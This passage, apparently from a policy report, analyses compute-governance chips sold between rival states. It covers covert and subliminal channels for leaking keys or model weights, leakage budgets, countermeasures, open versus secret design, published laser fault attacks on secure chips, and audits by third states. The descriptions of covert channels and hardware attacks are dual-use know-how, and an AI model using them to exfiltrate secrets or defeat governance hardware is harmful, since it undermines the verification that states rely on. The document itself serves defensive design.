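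A device can also hide a few bits in a signature without the host noticing, even if the receiver doesn't know the secret key. *Nuclear Command and Control* describes a device that tries random numbers until ten agreed bits of the signature match the hidden message. This takes about 1,024 attempts, and each further bit doubles that number, so 20 bits would take about a million.

Simmons's history of the missile plan has gaps. ScienceBlogs' *revisited the mystery of the faulty disarmament protocol* (2018) reports that the National Security Agency accepted the flaw in theory but thought it easy to prevent in practice. One of the blog's readers doubted that the arms treaty Simmons mentions limited Minuteman missiles. The United States never used the scheme, which Simmons attributed to its high cost. The mathematics doesn't depend on that history, and Simmons's 1998 paper extends the mathematics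 to any message with redundant parts, including error-correcting codes.

### Six ways out of a governance mechanism

An auditor should check at least six ways in which information could leave the device.

| Way out | How it could carry a hidden bit | What the auditor should ask |
|---|---|---|
| Message content | The last digit of a temperature or clock reading is odd or even | Can B predict or check every field? |
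| Free choices in signatures | The device picks one of many valid signatures | How many valid signatures can one message have? |
| Timing | A reply leaves slightly early or slightly late | Who decides when a message leaves the site? |
| Message length | The device adds an optional field or some padding | Are all messages of one type the same length? |
| Error patterns | The device reports a false fault or asks to try again | How many faults may occur before somebody investigates? |
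| Physical emissions | The device varies its radio noise, sound, heat or power use | How close could somebody place a receiver? |

Error patterns can carry data quickly. Gligor describes a channel in the Secure Xenix operating system on an IBM PS/2 computer. One program fills or frees space in a shared table of files. A second program, which should not receive anything from the first, tries to open a file and checks whether the attempt fails. Gligor calculates that this channel could carry 47.63 bits per second, enough to send a 256-bit key in just over five seconds. A slower channel, which uses attempts to delete a directory, could carry 0.512 bits per second and would take a little over eight minutes to send the same key.

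### A leakage budget

B can calculate the most information that hidden bits in signatures could reveal. The calculation assumes that each signed message has 256 free bits, that A can read them all, and that A controls 100,000 chips' worth of altered devices in B's data centres. In the first case, each chip sends a signed licence renewal request four times a year. In the second, it sends one attestation a minute, or 525,600 a year.

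| | Four requests a year | One attestation a minute |
|---|---|---|
| Hidden data from one chip in a year | 1,024 bits (128 bytes) | 16.8 megabytes |
| Hidden data from 100,000 chips in a year | 12.8 megabytes | 1.7 terabytes |
| Messages needed to leak a 256-bit key | 1 | 1 |
| Time for 100,000 chips to leak a one-terabyte model | About 78,000 years | About 7 months |

B's original 10,000 chips would need ten times as long to leak the model, or about six years at one attestation a minute. Sending fewer messages therefore protects the weights of a large model very well, but it cannot protect a key, because a whole key fits in the first message.

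Other secrets fall between these two. At four requests a year, 10,000 chips could leak 1.28 megabytes, or roughly 200,000 words of plain text, which is enough for a detailed account of how B trains its models.

If A had no copy of the signing keys, the devices would have to use trial and error. At 20 bits per message, sending a 256-bit key would take 13 messages, or more than three years from a single chip. But 13 chips with access to the same key could send it in one round of renewals. B should therefore insist that each device create its signing key after A's chipmaker has handed over the device, using random numbers that A could not have predicted.

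### The limits in older US standards

When the US Department of Defense (1985) set its criteria for secure computers, it also had to decide how much leakage to tolerate, because engineers could not remove every covert channel at an acceptable cost. Its *A Guideline on Covert Channels* treats a rate above 100 bits per second as high, because many computer terminals then ran at about that speed. It accepts channels below 1 bit per second in most settings. It also recommends that systems be able to record the use of channels that may exceed 1 bit in ten seconds.

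These limits would not protect B. At 1 bit per second, a chip could leak a 256-bit key in 4 minutes and 16 seconds, and 100,000 chips could together leak 394 gigabytes a year. Four signatures a year with 256 free bits each amount to only 0.00003 bits per second, far below the rate at which the department wanted records, but the first signature could contain a key. The criteria also asked developers to estimate each channel separately and did not require them to consider what several channels could carry together, although Gligor recommended it.

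Moskowitz and Kang (1994), in *Covert Channels*, explained why an average rate is the wrong measure for short secrets. If a channel's first bit takes one second and each later bit takes twice as long as the one before, its long-run capacity is zero. Yet the first ten bits arrive within 1,023 seconds, or about 17 minutes, and ten bits would have been enough to identify a missile silo. Moskowitz and Kang proposed a "small message criterion", which sets limits on how quickly and how accurately a message of a given length may leak.

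Proctor and Neumann (1992), in *Architectural Implications of Covert Channels*, objected to tolerating even slow channels. They argued that many applications should accept no leakage. They also argued that computers which handled several levels of secrecy without covert channels were then "grossly impractical", and they wanted fundamental changes in how engineers built such systems. Their objection is convincing for a device that has access to keys.

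Current US guidance sets no universal speed limit for hidden channels. CSF Tools' *Covert Channel Analysis* reproduces a control from NIST's security catalogue under which organisations identify likely channels and estimate their maximum bandwidth. The control is not in NIST's standard baselines for low-, moderate- or high-impact systems, so A and B would have to write their own requirement.

### Removing the choice from signatures

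The simplest remedy for subliminal channels is a signature scheme that allows only one valid signature for each message. *Nuclear Command and Control* recommends RSA, a long-established scheme, in a form that uses no random number. B's equipment can check the signature with the public key. If the signature is valid, B knows that the device could not have produced a different valid one for that message, even if its circuits contain a trojan.

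B needs a scheme in which only one valid signature exists for each message. Some modern schemes don't guarantee this, even though they require the device to calculate r from the message and its secret key, so that an honest device always gives the same signature for the same message. B cannot check that calculation without the secret key, so a dishonest device could choose r freely and still produce a valid signature.

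A sufficiently large quantum computer could forge RSA signatures. Petrie and Aarne would prefer quantum-resistant cryptography, and Davidad advises including it because A and B may need it during the hardware's lifetime. But ML-DSA, the main new US standard for quantum-resistant signatures, allows many valid signatures for one message, so using it would bring the subliminal channel back.

The two sides can instead generate the random number together. In the toy example, the device secretly picks 4 and sends B the remainder of 5<sup>4</sup> divided by 23, which is also 4. B's equipment then picks 5 and sends it to the device. The device must use the sum, 9, as r. B calculates 5<sup>5</sup>, which leaves a remainder of 20, and multiplies this by the 4 it received. The result, 80, leaves a remainder of 11, which must equal x in the signature. This confirms to B that the device used B's number,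 and with real keys the numbers are far too large for B to work out r. A may recover r, but since B chose part of it at random, r contains no message.

The device can still leak data by refusing to finish a signature. It could report a fault whenever the signature's first bit did not match the bit to be leaked, then try again with new numbers. Hiding one bit in a signature would take two attempts on average, and hiding eight would take 256. B should count such faults and disconnect any device that has too many. Adapting the method to ML-DSA is also much harder than using it with ElGamal's scheme.

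### Controlling the connection

Closing other hidden channels requires control over the connection. B could pass all of the device's messages through its own gateway, which would compare every field with its expected value, check the signature and hold the message until a scheduled time. The gateway has no signing key, so it cannot forge a receipt. B could use it to block messages, but A would notice that they had stopped arriving.

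Simmons's example shows why the signature scheme must allow only one valid signature per message. The United States also planned to check every message, and would have missed the hidden bits. With such a scheme, the gateway can control content, length and timing without relying on A's chip. The gateway still works if a later firmware update adds a covert channel, which meets Davidad's requirement that the protection survive all updates.

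With a fixed format, every message of a given type has the same fields and length. With fixed timing, the device sends a message in every scheduled slot, even if it has nothing new to report. A missing message can still carry information, so the gateway should treat it as a fault. Fixed timing also delays urgent reports until the next slot. The delay matters little for a quarterly receipt but would be a nuisance for chips that need approval before each job.

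Where a strict schedule would be too slow, B could disguise the timing. Moskowitz and Kang describe a "pump", a buffer that passes messages from a less secret system to a more secret one and returns each acknowledgement after a partly random delay. The delay follows the recent average, so the pump hides most of the timing signal without slowing the system much. Gligor cites a similar method, "fuzzy time", which loosens the link between the clock a program sees and real time. It slowed a VAX computer by 5–6%.

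Random disturbance can reduce performance much more in other systems. Moskowitz and Kang consider a database in which every user with a copy of a record must approve any change to it. A malicious user can send a hidden 1 by refusing. To obscure this, the designers could make the other users refuse at random. If there are 15 users in all and each refuses 20% of the time, an honest change takes about 28 attempts to succeed. The hidden channel would still carry about 0.03 bits per attempt, so an attacker could leak a key in several thousand attempts.

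A data diode is a link that physically allows data to travel in only one direction. It can be built from an optical fibre with a light source at one end and a detector at the other, with no return fibre. Davidad wants every core function of a flexHEG to work behind a diode that only lets data in, or with no connection at all. New rules could arrive by broadcast, and a chip could work out its location from signed satellite signals without replying. This method would need protection against an owner who records the signals and replays them to chips elsewhere.

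An inward diode stops all reports through that link, including the ones A wants. A can still enforce rules if it trusts the device to stop forbidden work, but it cannot confirm remotely which firmware the chips are running. The sender also receives no acknowledgement, so it has to repeat each broadcast until every chip has probably received it. B still faces a risk from incoming data, because a secret number in a broadcast could trigger a hidden shutdown.

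Fully disconnecting the data centre removes that trigger, but a device can still store data that leaves the site later. A failed chip that B sends back to A's chipmaker for repair, for example, might have a key in its memory. B should instead destroy failed chips on its own premises, with A's inspectors present if A needs to know that nobody reused them. People and replacement parts entering or leaving the site also need to be checked.

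Physical emissions are harder to block. Davidad proposes masking them with electromagnetic and ultrasonic noise from the secure enclosure. He argues that it should be possible to list and block every path a signal could take out of the device, because the device's surface is limited and signals weaken with distance. He presents this as a reason to think the problem is solvable and does not claim that anyone has solved it. A signal that spreads freely is 10,000 times weaker at 100 metres than at one metre, but power cables and pipes can carry a signal further, and a receiver can average out some noise by listening for longer.

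### One instrument for the host and the inspector

Nuclear inspectors call equipment an "information barrier" if it makes a sensitive measurement and reveals only an agreed result, which can be just a green light for "yes" or a red light for "no". The host and the inspector must both trust it. To check warheads, Kütt and Glaser built one around a vintage processor.

A monitoring device can hide more information in a larger report. *Nuclear Command and Control* describes sealed seismic sensors designed to verify a nuclear test ban treaty. Each would have sent about 100 million bits a day, and the host could not have predicted the readings exactly. A sensor rigged to change one bit in every thousand could have sent 100,000 hidden bits a day, even with a unique RSA signature on every message. By comparison, a red or green light reveals at most one bit per measurement.

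The designers of the seismic sensors also had to prevent either side from copying the signing key. They planned for each sensor to create its key only after both sides had sealed the sensor. To discourage hidden functions, one side would build several sensors and the other would choose some to dismantle. If the builder altered one of ten sensors and the other side dismantled nine at random, the altered sensor would have a 10% chance of being the one left. This assumes that the side dismantling the sensors would recognise the alteration.

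A and B could use a similar barrier for AI chips. The guarantee processors could combine their receipts inside B's data centre and show a single light for the whole cluster, which would be green if every training run stayed below the limit and red otherwise. Inspectors would already have to visit the site to examine the enclosures of early flexHEGs. They could look at the light and leave without any electronic equipment, so B would not have to send A a signed message. But A would need to be sure that the light was connected to the real guarantee processors, and it would learn of a violation only at the next visit.

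### What B can prove and what it can only limit

B can prove a strict limit on how much information each message passing through its gateway can carry. If N different messages would pass the gateway's checks in a particular slot, the one that leaves can carry at most log<sub>2</sub> N bits. When B can predict the whole message and the message has only one valid signature, N is 1 and the limit is zero bits. This holds even if A designed the chip to spy, provided the gateway works properly and controls message timing.

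A "yes" or "no" that B cannot predict carries at most one bit. Four such answers a year from one chip would take 64 years to leak a 256-bit key, but 256 chips with the same key could leak it in one round. B should therefore ask for one answer per cluster instead of one per chip.

No similar proof exists for physical emissions. Gligor's methods estimate the capacity of channels an analyst has already identified, and a trojan could transmit nothing while B's engineers were measuring. Moskowitz and Kang doubted that designers could ever remove every covert channel from a practical high-security system. B can measure emissions, add shielding and keep strangers at a distance, but the resulting limit will hold only if its engineers have thought of every route.

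B can make the remaining leakage less useful by changing its keys often. Suppose its engineers are confident that no chip can leak more than one bit an hour through emissions. If B changes a 256-bit key every day, at most 24 bits of it can leak while it is in use, leaving 232 for A to guess. An old key would also be useless to A unless A had recorded the data B encrypted with it. Model weights are too large to steal at that rate, but B cannot replace a training method after A has learned it.

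## Open design or secrecy: which better protects a governance mechanism

State B's checks depend on information that A's chipmaker could withhold, such as the source code, circuit layouts and construction of the secure enclosure. A has a security reason to withhold it, because a description detailed enough for B to find a hidden function may also help B break the device. Cryptographers long ago settled a similar question in favour of openness, but their reasons apply much better to some parts of a flexHEG than to others.

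### Kerckhoffs's principle

In 1883 the Dutch-born linguist Auguste Kerckhoffs wrote that a military cipher should stay secure even if the enemy knew everything about it except the key. An army can't hide a system that thousands of its soldiers use and may need years to replace it, but it can change a key in minutes.

The mathematics of modern ciphers strengthens the case for open design. An attacker who knows everything about a good cipher except its 128-bit key still has far too many possible keys to try. If the designers also kept the cipher secret, and the attacker had a million plausible designs to consider, trying every key with every design would multiply the work by a million, or about 2<sup>20</sup>. Making the key 20 bits longer would add as much work, and the designers could replace the key if it leaked.

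Kerckhoffs's principle requires a system to stay secure even if its design is published, but it doesn't require anyone to publish it. Cryptographers usually publish anyway, because a cipher that many experts have tried and failed to break deserves more trust than one that only its designers have examined.

### The case for an open mechanism

One argument for openness is that the strongest attackers will learn the design whatever A does. Petrie and Aarne include the states bound by an agreement among its potential attackers. A state that cheats secretly might assign hundreds of specialists to an attack, and one that openly breaks the agreement might assign thousands. Such states may also help design and manufacture the devices, and would then know the design even if nobody published it. Even if A kept B out of the design work, B would own 10,000 devices and could take some apart. Opening a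 case might erase the keys, but B's engineers could study whatever sensors and circuits survived.

Outside review also finds flaws that makers miss. Aarne and Petrie argue that commercial chipmakers compromise on security testing because they are racing their competitors, and that buyers are poorly equipped to notice. They expect a patient, open process with expert review to produce significantly more secure chips, though they admit that open-source projects usually have limited resources. Infosecurity Magazine's *Security Researchers Find 47 Zero-Days at Pwn2Own Berlin* (2026) reports that outside researchers at a contest in May 2026 found 47 previously unknown flaws in finished products in three days and won almost $1.3 million.

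Finally, B may refuse a sealed box, since it cannot rule out a hidden shutdown function in a design it has never seen.

A has good reason to show B the design, because B is able to learn it and refuses to trust a secret one. This doesn't justify showing it to everyone else, since B's experts could read it in confidence. The case for full publication depends on whether the public would find flaws that both states' experts had missed, and on whether other states also need to trust the device.

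### Why physical protection is different

A good cipher can be practically unbreakable, but a secure enclosure can only make an attack slower and more expensive. An attacker who knows where the sensors are and what they miss can avoid a lot of trial and error. Petrie and Aarne say that hardware security favours attackers more than cryptography does, and that makers commonly rely on obscurity. They think this is probably why the makers of the highest-rated enclosures publish so little about them. Nobody had publicly broken those devices when Petrie and Aarne wrote, although researchers had broken an older IBM model. That record is encouraging but may be incomplete, because a state that had broken one would be unlikely to announce it.

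Evaluators under Common Criteria, an international scheme for certifying the security of products, rate an attack by the time, expertise, equipment and access it needs, and by how much the attacker must know about the design. An attack that requires confidential documents counts as harder than one that requires only public ones. Publishing the documents can therefore make a device look weaker, even though the device has not changed.

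How much secrecy helps depends on how many devices the attacker wants to break. Suppose working out a secret enclosure design costs $50 million, and defeating each enclosure then costs $20,000.

| Attacker's aim | Cost with a secret design | Cost with a published design | Saving from publication |
|---|---|---|---|
| Steal a model from one device | $50.02 million | $20,000 | 99.96% |
| Break the training limit on 10,000 devices | $250 million | $200 million | 20% |

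The figures are only illustrative, but other figures would give the same pattern. The attacker has to discover the design only once and can then use that knowledge on every device. Secrecy is therefore a weak defence against B breaking the limit on all its chips, but a much better one against a criminal group that wants to steal one model. The argument that states will learn the design anyway does not apply to such outsiders.

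Secrecy also hides deliberately planted weaknesses. Petrie and Aarne warn that a state involved in the design might make the enclosure vulnerable to a particular kind of laser attack. If the design were kept secret from the other parties, that state would have a head start in exploiting the weakness. Aarne and Petrie consider physical defences less suitable for formal proof than firmware or logic, and suggest that rival states design the enclosure together from the start. The states would then all know the design, though it would not necessarily be public.

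### The Clipper chip

The US government tried a secret design for a similar purpose in the 1990s. The Clipper chip encrypted telephone calls and other communications but let the authorities listen in when they had legal permission. Blaze's *Key Escrow from a Safe Distance* explains that the chip started each encrypted communication by sending a copy of the key, which was itself encrypted so that the government could recover it. The cipher, Skipjack, was classified. This helped to enforce the scheme, because manufacturers that didn't know the cipher could not make compatible devices that lacked government access.

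To reassure the public, the government let a panel of five outside experts examine Skipjack. In July 1993 they reported that they saw no significant risk of a shortcut for breaking it, and that its strength did not depend on keeping it secret.

Matt Blaze, a researcher at AT&T Bell Laboratories, then tested a prototype card that used the same system. According to the digital-rights group EFF, he did so without pay or a formal contract. *Protocol Failure in the Escrowed Encryption Standard* (Blaze, 1994) described a flaw that let two users encrypt their messages while denying the authorities a usable copy of the key. The flaw did not let a third party read anyone's messages. An AT&T spokesman said the Clipper chip differed from the card, and NIST (1994) maintained that the government had met its basic design objective.

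The panel seems to have been right about the cipher. After the government declassified Skipjack in 1998, researchers found an attack on a version with 31 of its 32 rounds of scrambling, but not on the full version. The panel had assessed the cipher, but the flaw Blaze found was in the system around it. A and B could make the same mistake if they asked a few experts to approve the cryptography but not the way a chip decides that a training run complies.

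Clipper is weaker evidence against secrecy. Blaze found the flaw by experimenting with a closed device, without access to the classified cipher. The government had effectively given up on Clipper by 1996, but the flaw was only one reason. Many companies and privacy advocates objected to government access to keys, and would have done so even if the chip had no flaws.

### A public hacking contest

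Raspberry Pi, a British maker of small computers, took a more open approach with the RP2350, a microcontroller (a simple computer on one chip) that costs about a dollar. In August 2024 it offered $10,000 to the first person who could extract a secret number from the chip's permanent memory within a month. When nobody had done so, according to Raspberry Pi's *Security through transparency*, the company extended the deadline to the end of the year and doubled the prize. It then received four valid entries and paid all four winners in full, a total of $80,000. A separately hired team found a fifth weakness.

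All the attacks required physical access to the chip. Muench, Cullen and colleagues note in *Security through Transparency* that the attacks worked even though the chip had dedicated protection against deliberately induced errors. Raspberry Pi said it had overestimated both how well its detectors worked and how expensive a laser attack would be.

In July 2025, about six months after announcing the results, the company released a new version of the chip. According to Raspberry Pi's *RP2350 A4, RP2354, and a new Hacking Challenge*, the new version fixed four of the five weaknesses. The fifth lets a well-equipped laboratory read parts of the permanent memory, so the company advised customers to store secrets in a form that is harder to reconstruct. It also stopped making the old version and withdrew unsold stock, but chips already in products kept their original circuits.

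Raspberry Pi spent $80,000 on prizes, plus the cost of the hired team, and learned about serious flaws before many customers depended on the chip for security. That is a small sum to spend to avoid discovering such flaws in B's data centre. The contest mainly showed the value of inviting attacks and publishing the results. It did not test a completely open design, since the permanent memory, for example, was an off-the-shelf component.

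The first month also shows that a contest nobody wins is weak evidence of security. If Raspberry Pi had ended the contest then, it could have advertised the RP2350 as a chip nobody had broken. The same caution applies to its second contest, which offers $20,000 for a way to infer an encryption key from the chip's power use. After almost six months without a winner, the company turned off some of the protection to make the task easier, according to Raspberry Pi's *RP2350 Hacking Challenge 2* (2026). It later moved the deadline to 31 October 2026. One reader commented that the prize was too small to attract people with the necessary skills. A and B would need to offer much more for a device that protects an AI model worth billions.

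### An open chip with a flaw

TROPIC01 is a better test of open hardware. The Czech company Tropic Square makes this secure element (a small chip designed to store keys) and publishes its logic design and firmware, much as the OpenTitan and Caliptra projects do. Trezor uses TROPIC01 in a device for storing cryptocurrency.

Tropic Square gave the chip to Ledger Donjon, the security laboratory of Trezor's competitor Ledger. According to crypto.news' *Trezor says Safe 7 funds are safe after Ledger finds chip flaw*, the laboratory told Tropic Square in January 2026 that it had successfully attacked the chip with a laser. The attack made the chip accept firmware without a valid signature, which would be a serious failure in a governance mechanism. In June, Tropic Square's *Potential Bypass of Firmware Verification by Laser Fault Injection* (2026) reported that the flaw affected every production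 chip in use. Tropic Square recommended a setting that would make the attack harder but not prevent it, and expected to have a more resistant chip by the end of the year.

*Ledger Donjon Discloses Vulnerability in Trezor TROPIC 01 Chip* reports that the researchers used the published code to identify the routine they needed to disrupt, and notes that an attacker could do the same. This supports the case for secrecy, although the attack still required a specialised laboratory and direct access to the silicon.

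A second flaw complicates the picture. Ledger Donjon had spent weeks trying and failing to break another feature, which protects stored secrets. Tropic Square's engineers then found a weakness in it that required a deep understanding of the chip. They told the laboratory only that a weakness existed, and the laboratory then found a way in. Expert knowledge of the design and knowing that a weakness existed evidently both mattered. Tropic Square is withholding the details until spring 2027.

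Closed and certified products have similar problems. Ledger Donjon's *Bypassing Tangem Card Security with a Laser Attack* describes an attack on Tangem's hardware wallet, a card that protects its owner's cryptocurrency and whose chip has a high Common Criteria rating, EAL6+. The laboratory's equipment cost about $250,000, according to The Block's *Ledger researchers disclose Tangem card flaw*. Nobody can patch the cards already in circulation. Tangem disputes that the attack matters much in practice. Heriveaux's earlier *Black Box Laser Fault Injection On A Secure Memory* (2020) studied a security chip with confidential firmware as a black box.

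These cases show that neither publication nor certification makes a chip safe from a laboratory with a laser. They don't show whether open or closed chips are harder to break, because researchers choose their targets and nobody knows how many attacks remain secret. If a guarantee processor has similar flaws, the enclosure must keep the laser away from it. In the sale between rivals, the main benefit of openness is that B can look for such flaws itself before accepting the chips.

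### What changes when AI can find flaws

AI makes published code easier for both attackers and defenders to search. In the final of DARPA's AI Cyber Challenge in August 2025, the teams' systems searched software for flaws and repaired them without human help. They found 54 flaws that the organisers had planted, repaired 43 of them, and also found 18 real flaws. AI systems have improved considerably since then, so A and B should assume that any state can search a small program thoroughly.

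Keeping the source code secret would not prevent such a search. B's engineers may be able to extract the binary from a chip, and AI can help them work out what it does. A's secrecy would slow that search, but it would also slow B's search for a hidden shutdown function.

Once a flaw is known, it needs to be repaired quickly. Cybernews' *Researcher hacks into "Steal My Bitcoin" server in PHP security test* describes a server whose owner deliberately did not install a published security patch. A researcher broke in within a day of the start of the challenge, about three hours after the owner added a page that made the attack possible. The report does not credit AI with the break-in, but AI can probably make such attacks even faster.

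Defenders can also use AI to write repairs quickly, but the repairs only help if they can be installed. The signers can update the guarantee processor's firmware, but not code permanently built into the silicon. Raspberry Pi took about half a year to release repaired chips, and Tropic Square expected to need most of a year. AI might find the next flaw in an afternoon, but a factory would still need months to produce a replacement chip, and somebody would have to open B's sealed enclosures to install it.

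The permanent code should therefore be as short as possible, and each state should use its own AI systems to search it for flaws before manufacture. Even then, the state with the better AI would have an advantage, because it could find a flaw that the other state missed and might approve the design in order to use the flaw later. A formal proof of the code would reduce this advantage, but it would not rule out an attack that uses a laser to make the hardware deviate from the code.

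AI is also less of a direct threat to the enclosure than to the code. It can suggest where to drill, but an attacker still needs equipment, time and devices to practise on. Keeping a design secret gives more protection when an attacker must test each guess on a physical device than when a computer can test millions.

### Open logic with secret values

The simplest compromise is to publish how the device works and keep only certain values secret, as Kerckhoffs recommended. These values should be different in every device, so that a stolen one works in only one device and does much less damage. Petrie and Aarne illustrate this with an enclosure that loses its key if somebody damages it, which leaves the accelerator unable to decrypt the firmware it needs to run. If all accelerators used the same firmware, an attacker could restart all of them with one decrypted copy, which a single employee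 of the manufacturer could leak.

Secret values can protect a process as well as a key. Petrie and Aarne describe a way to check traffic between accelerators when a device cannot verify all of it. Every block of data carries what appears to be a signature, but only some are genuine, and a secret random number that the two devices share determines which. The receiver then checks a random selection of the genuine signatures.

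If the receiver checks an average of one block in 100, an attacker who knows the whole method but not the secret number has only about a 0.7% chance (0.99<sup>500</sup>) of changing 500 blocks undetected. The designers can publish everything about the method except the secret numbers, and the devices can choose new ones for every connection.

The same approach could strengthen an enclosure. Each one could have a slightly different mesh or different alarm thresholds, so an attacker who had practised on ten enclosures would still be somewhat uncertain about the eleventh. The variation would have to be large enough to hinder the attacker without causing false alarms. As with signing keys, B would want the values created after the enclosure left A's control.

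### Delayed publication and disclosure to the parties

The organisers of Pwn2Own, the contest in May 2026, give companies 90 days to repair a flaw before publishing it. Ninety days suits software but is much too short for silicon. Tropic Square plans to publish the details of TROPIC01's second flaw a few months after the new chip becomes available. Eben Upton of Raspberry Pi accepts that the best approach may change as more vulnerable devices come into use, but he objects to companies pretending everything is fine when attackers already know about a flaw.

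The delay before publishing a flaw in a governance mechanism should depend on how long it takes to protect the devices in use. If the flaw were in the enclosure, the parties could use the time to send inspectors to look for particular marks. Delay keeps the flaw from outsiders, but a state that already knows about it can use the time to exploit it. A and B would therefore need a rule requiring any party that finds a flaw to report it to the others, though neither could be sure that the other was obeying.

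The parties could instead share the design only among themselves, which fits the finding that secrecy protects mainly against outsiders. But a secret is hard to keep when many reviewers know it. Suppose five states each give 40 experts access, and each expert has an independent 0.1% chance of leaking the design in a year. The chance of at least one leak is 1 − 0.999<sup>200</sup>, or about 18% a year and 63% over five years. The enclosure should therefore remain secure even if the design leaks, with secrecy as an extra obstacle. Restricted disclosure also excludes independent researchers such as Blaze, and states outside the agreement would have to trust the reviewers.

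Different parts of a flexHEG need different rules:

| Part | Best approach | Main reason |
|---|---|---|
| Rules, specification and list of signers | Publish in full | Secrecy adds almost no protection, and everyone affected needs to know what the device may do |
| Guarantee processor's logic and updatable firmware | Publish in full | Reviewers can compare them with the specification, and the signers can repair the firmware |
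| Permanent start-up code | Publish after a long, well-paid search for flaws | Nobody can patch it after manufacture |
| Keys and random numbers | Keep secret, with different values in each device | One leak should not compromise all devices |
| Enclosure's sensors and alarm thresholds | Share with the parties, and publish the general method and test results | Details help outside attackers, but the parties must be able to look for planted weaknesses |
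| Newly discovered flaws | Tell the parties at once and publish the details after repair or replacement | Owners need time to protect their devices |

The enclosure is the hardest case. Publishing its full design would attract more reviewers, and the RP2350 contest suggests they would find weaknesses the designers had missed. The parties could get some of this benefit without handing over the drawings by giving sample enclosures to independent laboratories and paying large prizes for successful attacks. The laboratories would learn something about the design, but a state or criminal group with a stolen device could learn as much. A and B would be better off hearing about a weakness from a prize-winner than discovering it after thousands of enclosures were in use.

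## States that cannot audit the hardware themselves

Publishing a design lets every state read it, but few states have people who could find a hidden function in it. Suppose state C, which belongs to neither A's bloc nor B's, buys 1,000 flexHEG chips. A offers C the same terms as B, so C may read the source code, dismantle devices and station inspectors at the factory. But C has only a handful of chip engineers and no laboratory that can photograph a transistor, so it would learn little from these rights.

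More access does not solve this. Scher and Thiergart (2024) argue in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* that access, such as physical inspections of data centres, can often substitute for verification technology that does not exist yet. That helps B much more than C, because C's inspectors would not know what to look for.

Malaysia recently had a more basic version of this problem. On 30 November 2026 the server maker Gigabyte said a rack of 72 restricted Nvidia chips in a Shanghai data centre had originally gone to a Malaysian customer, according to The Rakyat Post's *Banned Nvidia Chips Found In China Came Through Malaysia* (2026). "We do not even know who is importing these chips," the trade minister, Johari Abdul Ghani, told parliament the next day. The Straits Times' *Malaysia asks US for Nvidia chip buyer list to enforce curbs* reports that he asked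 the United States for a list of the buyers. Malaysia lacks specific laws against re-exporting chips, but it has authority over its own ports and data centres, and it still needed foreign records to find out who had the chips. Auditing the chips themselves would be far harder.

### What a full audit takes

To repeat B's whole audit, a state would need at least five things. The Elcano Royal Institute's *Pax Silica* describes how the chip industry is spread across countries, which shows roughly where three of the five are located. The other two, imaging laboratories and formal-methods specialists, are harder to count, so for these the table lists the countries behind some of the best-known published work.

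| What the audit needs | What it is for | Where it is |
|---|---|---|
| Chip designers | Comparing the logic with the specification | Mostly in US companies, such as Nvidia and AMD |
| Design software | Repeating the steps from logic to layout | Mainly from US firms, such as Synopsys, and European ones, such as Siemens |
| A reference layout | Checking pictures of the finished chip | With the chip's designer and its factory; the most advanced factories are mainly in Taiwan and South Korea |
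| Formal-methods specialists | Proving that code meets its specification | Australia (the seL4 proof) and the United States (HACMS), among others |
| Imaging laboratories | Photographing the circuits | Germany (the Bochum experiment) and Switzerland (the sharpest X-ray images), among others |

The last two rows leave out whatever intelligence agencies can do in secret, but they still suggest that a state can contribute to an audit without being a superpower. However, the examples all come from rich countries, and even those can struggle to find staff, as the British centre that examined Huawei's equipment did. Even trained staff could not produce the reference layout, so C has to get it from A's chipmaker.

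### Relying on two rivals to check each other

Aarne and Petrie suggest a way for a state that cannot audit the hardware to avoid the need for an audit. They argue that if every device contains one guarantee processor from each of two blocs, each processor blocks the other's backdoors. Countries outside both blocs could then trust the device too, as long as they trusted the blocs not to collude.

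The argument depends on four premises:

1. Each bloc can find or block whatever the other has hidden.
2. Each bloc wants to do so, whoever the hidden function would harm.
3. A bloc that finds something will tell everyone affected.
4. C's devices are the same as the ones the blocs checked.

Even if all four are true, C's chips are not safe from a shutdown, because either processor can lock the device on its own.

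The weakest premise is the one about what each bloc wants. Suppose blocs A and B distrust each other, but both would prefer that no third country trained advanced models. Suppose also that the firmware counts every operation twice if the device's licence carries the country code of a third country, C. C's training runs would stop at half the agreed limit. Both processors would give the same wrong count, so the device would not lock. Chips in A and B would count correctly, so neither bloc would lose anything by leaving the double counting in place.

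This might not require A and B to collude. A's engineers could write the function into firmware that both blocs use, and B's could find it, realise that it affects only C, and say nothing. B might also keep quiet for fear that a scandal would drive other states out of the agreement. C could look for signs of a conspiracy between A and B and find none, because the two would not have conspired.

Cold War history makes such a shared interest believable. War on the Rocks' *The Good Old Days of the Cold War*, by William Potter and Sarah Bidgood, describes how the Soviet Union discovered in 1977 that South Africa was preparing a nuclear test site and told Washington. The United States and its allies then pressed South Africa until the preparations stopped. Moscow and Washington had also worked together on export controls after India's nuclear explosion in 1974. They supported each other on such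 matters so often that states without nuclear weapons complained of "superpower collusion".

Coe and Vaynman (2015) argue in *Collusion and the Nuclear Nonproliferation Regime* that only collusion between the superpowers to coerce some states could keep nuclear weapons from spreading widely. They trace this collusion to the effects of early proliferation on the superpowers' alliances. In an ISSF review forum, the historian Leopoldo Nuti gives more weight to the superpowers' strategic parity. If he is right, two evenly matched AI powers might have a similar reason to act together against a third.

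None of these cases involved a hidden function in anyone's equipment, and many third states probably benefited from the superpowers' cooperation. The cases show only that bitter rivals can want the same thing from a third state. The Quincy Institute's *Prospects and Problems for Reinvigorating Superpower Nuclear Cooperation* warns that competition is now eroding such cooperation. That makes collusion less likely, but it also makes A and B less likely to build a joint device. C needs them to cooperate enough to design a chip together, but not enough to hide something in it from C.

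The best safeguard is an examiner from outside both blocs who has full access to the design, examines devices chosen from C's own stock, and is free to publish. The examiner would have a reason to expose the double count because its own country could be targeted next. The update rule should also require at least one signature from outside the blocs, because under an ordinary 3-of-5 rule, A and B would need only one ally to approve the function.

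The examiner still has to find it. If each outside team had an illustrative 30% chance of finding it, the chance that at least one of five independent teams would succeed is 83% (1 − 0.7<sup>5</sup>).

A second safeguard is to make C's devices hard to single out. If all states drew their chips at random from the same stock and used identical licences, the double count would affect A and B as well. This would not stop every attack, because a secret message sent only to C's data centre could still activate a function.

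### A state without nuclear weapons practises inspecting warheads

Norway has no nuclear weapons and cannot legally learn how to make one, but it might want to confirm that another state had dismantled a warhead. In 2007 it began working with the United Kingdom on ways to do this. *The United Kingdom-Norway Initiative* (2015), by the two countries, calls their work the first such collaboration between a state with nuclear weapons and one without.

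The two countries together designed an information barrier that checks whether the ratio of plutonium-239 to plutonium-240 in an object is above an agreed threshold, and shows only "pass" or "fail". They built its electronics from standard commercial components. They wrote the software twice, in the high-level language Ada and in assembly language, which is much closer to the binary, to see which version would be easier for both sides to check.

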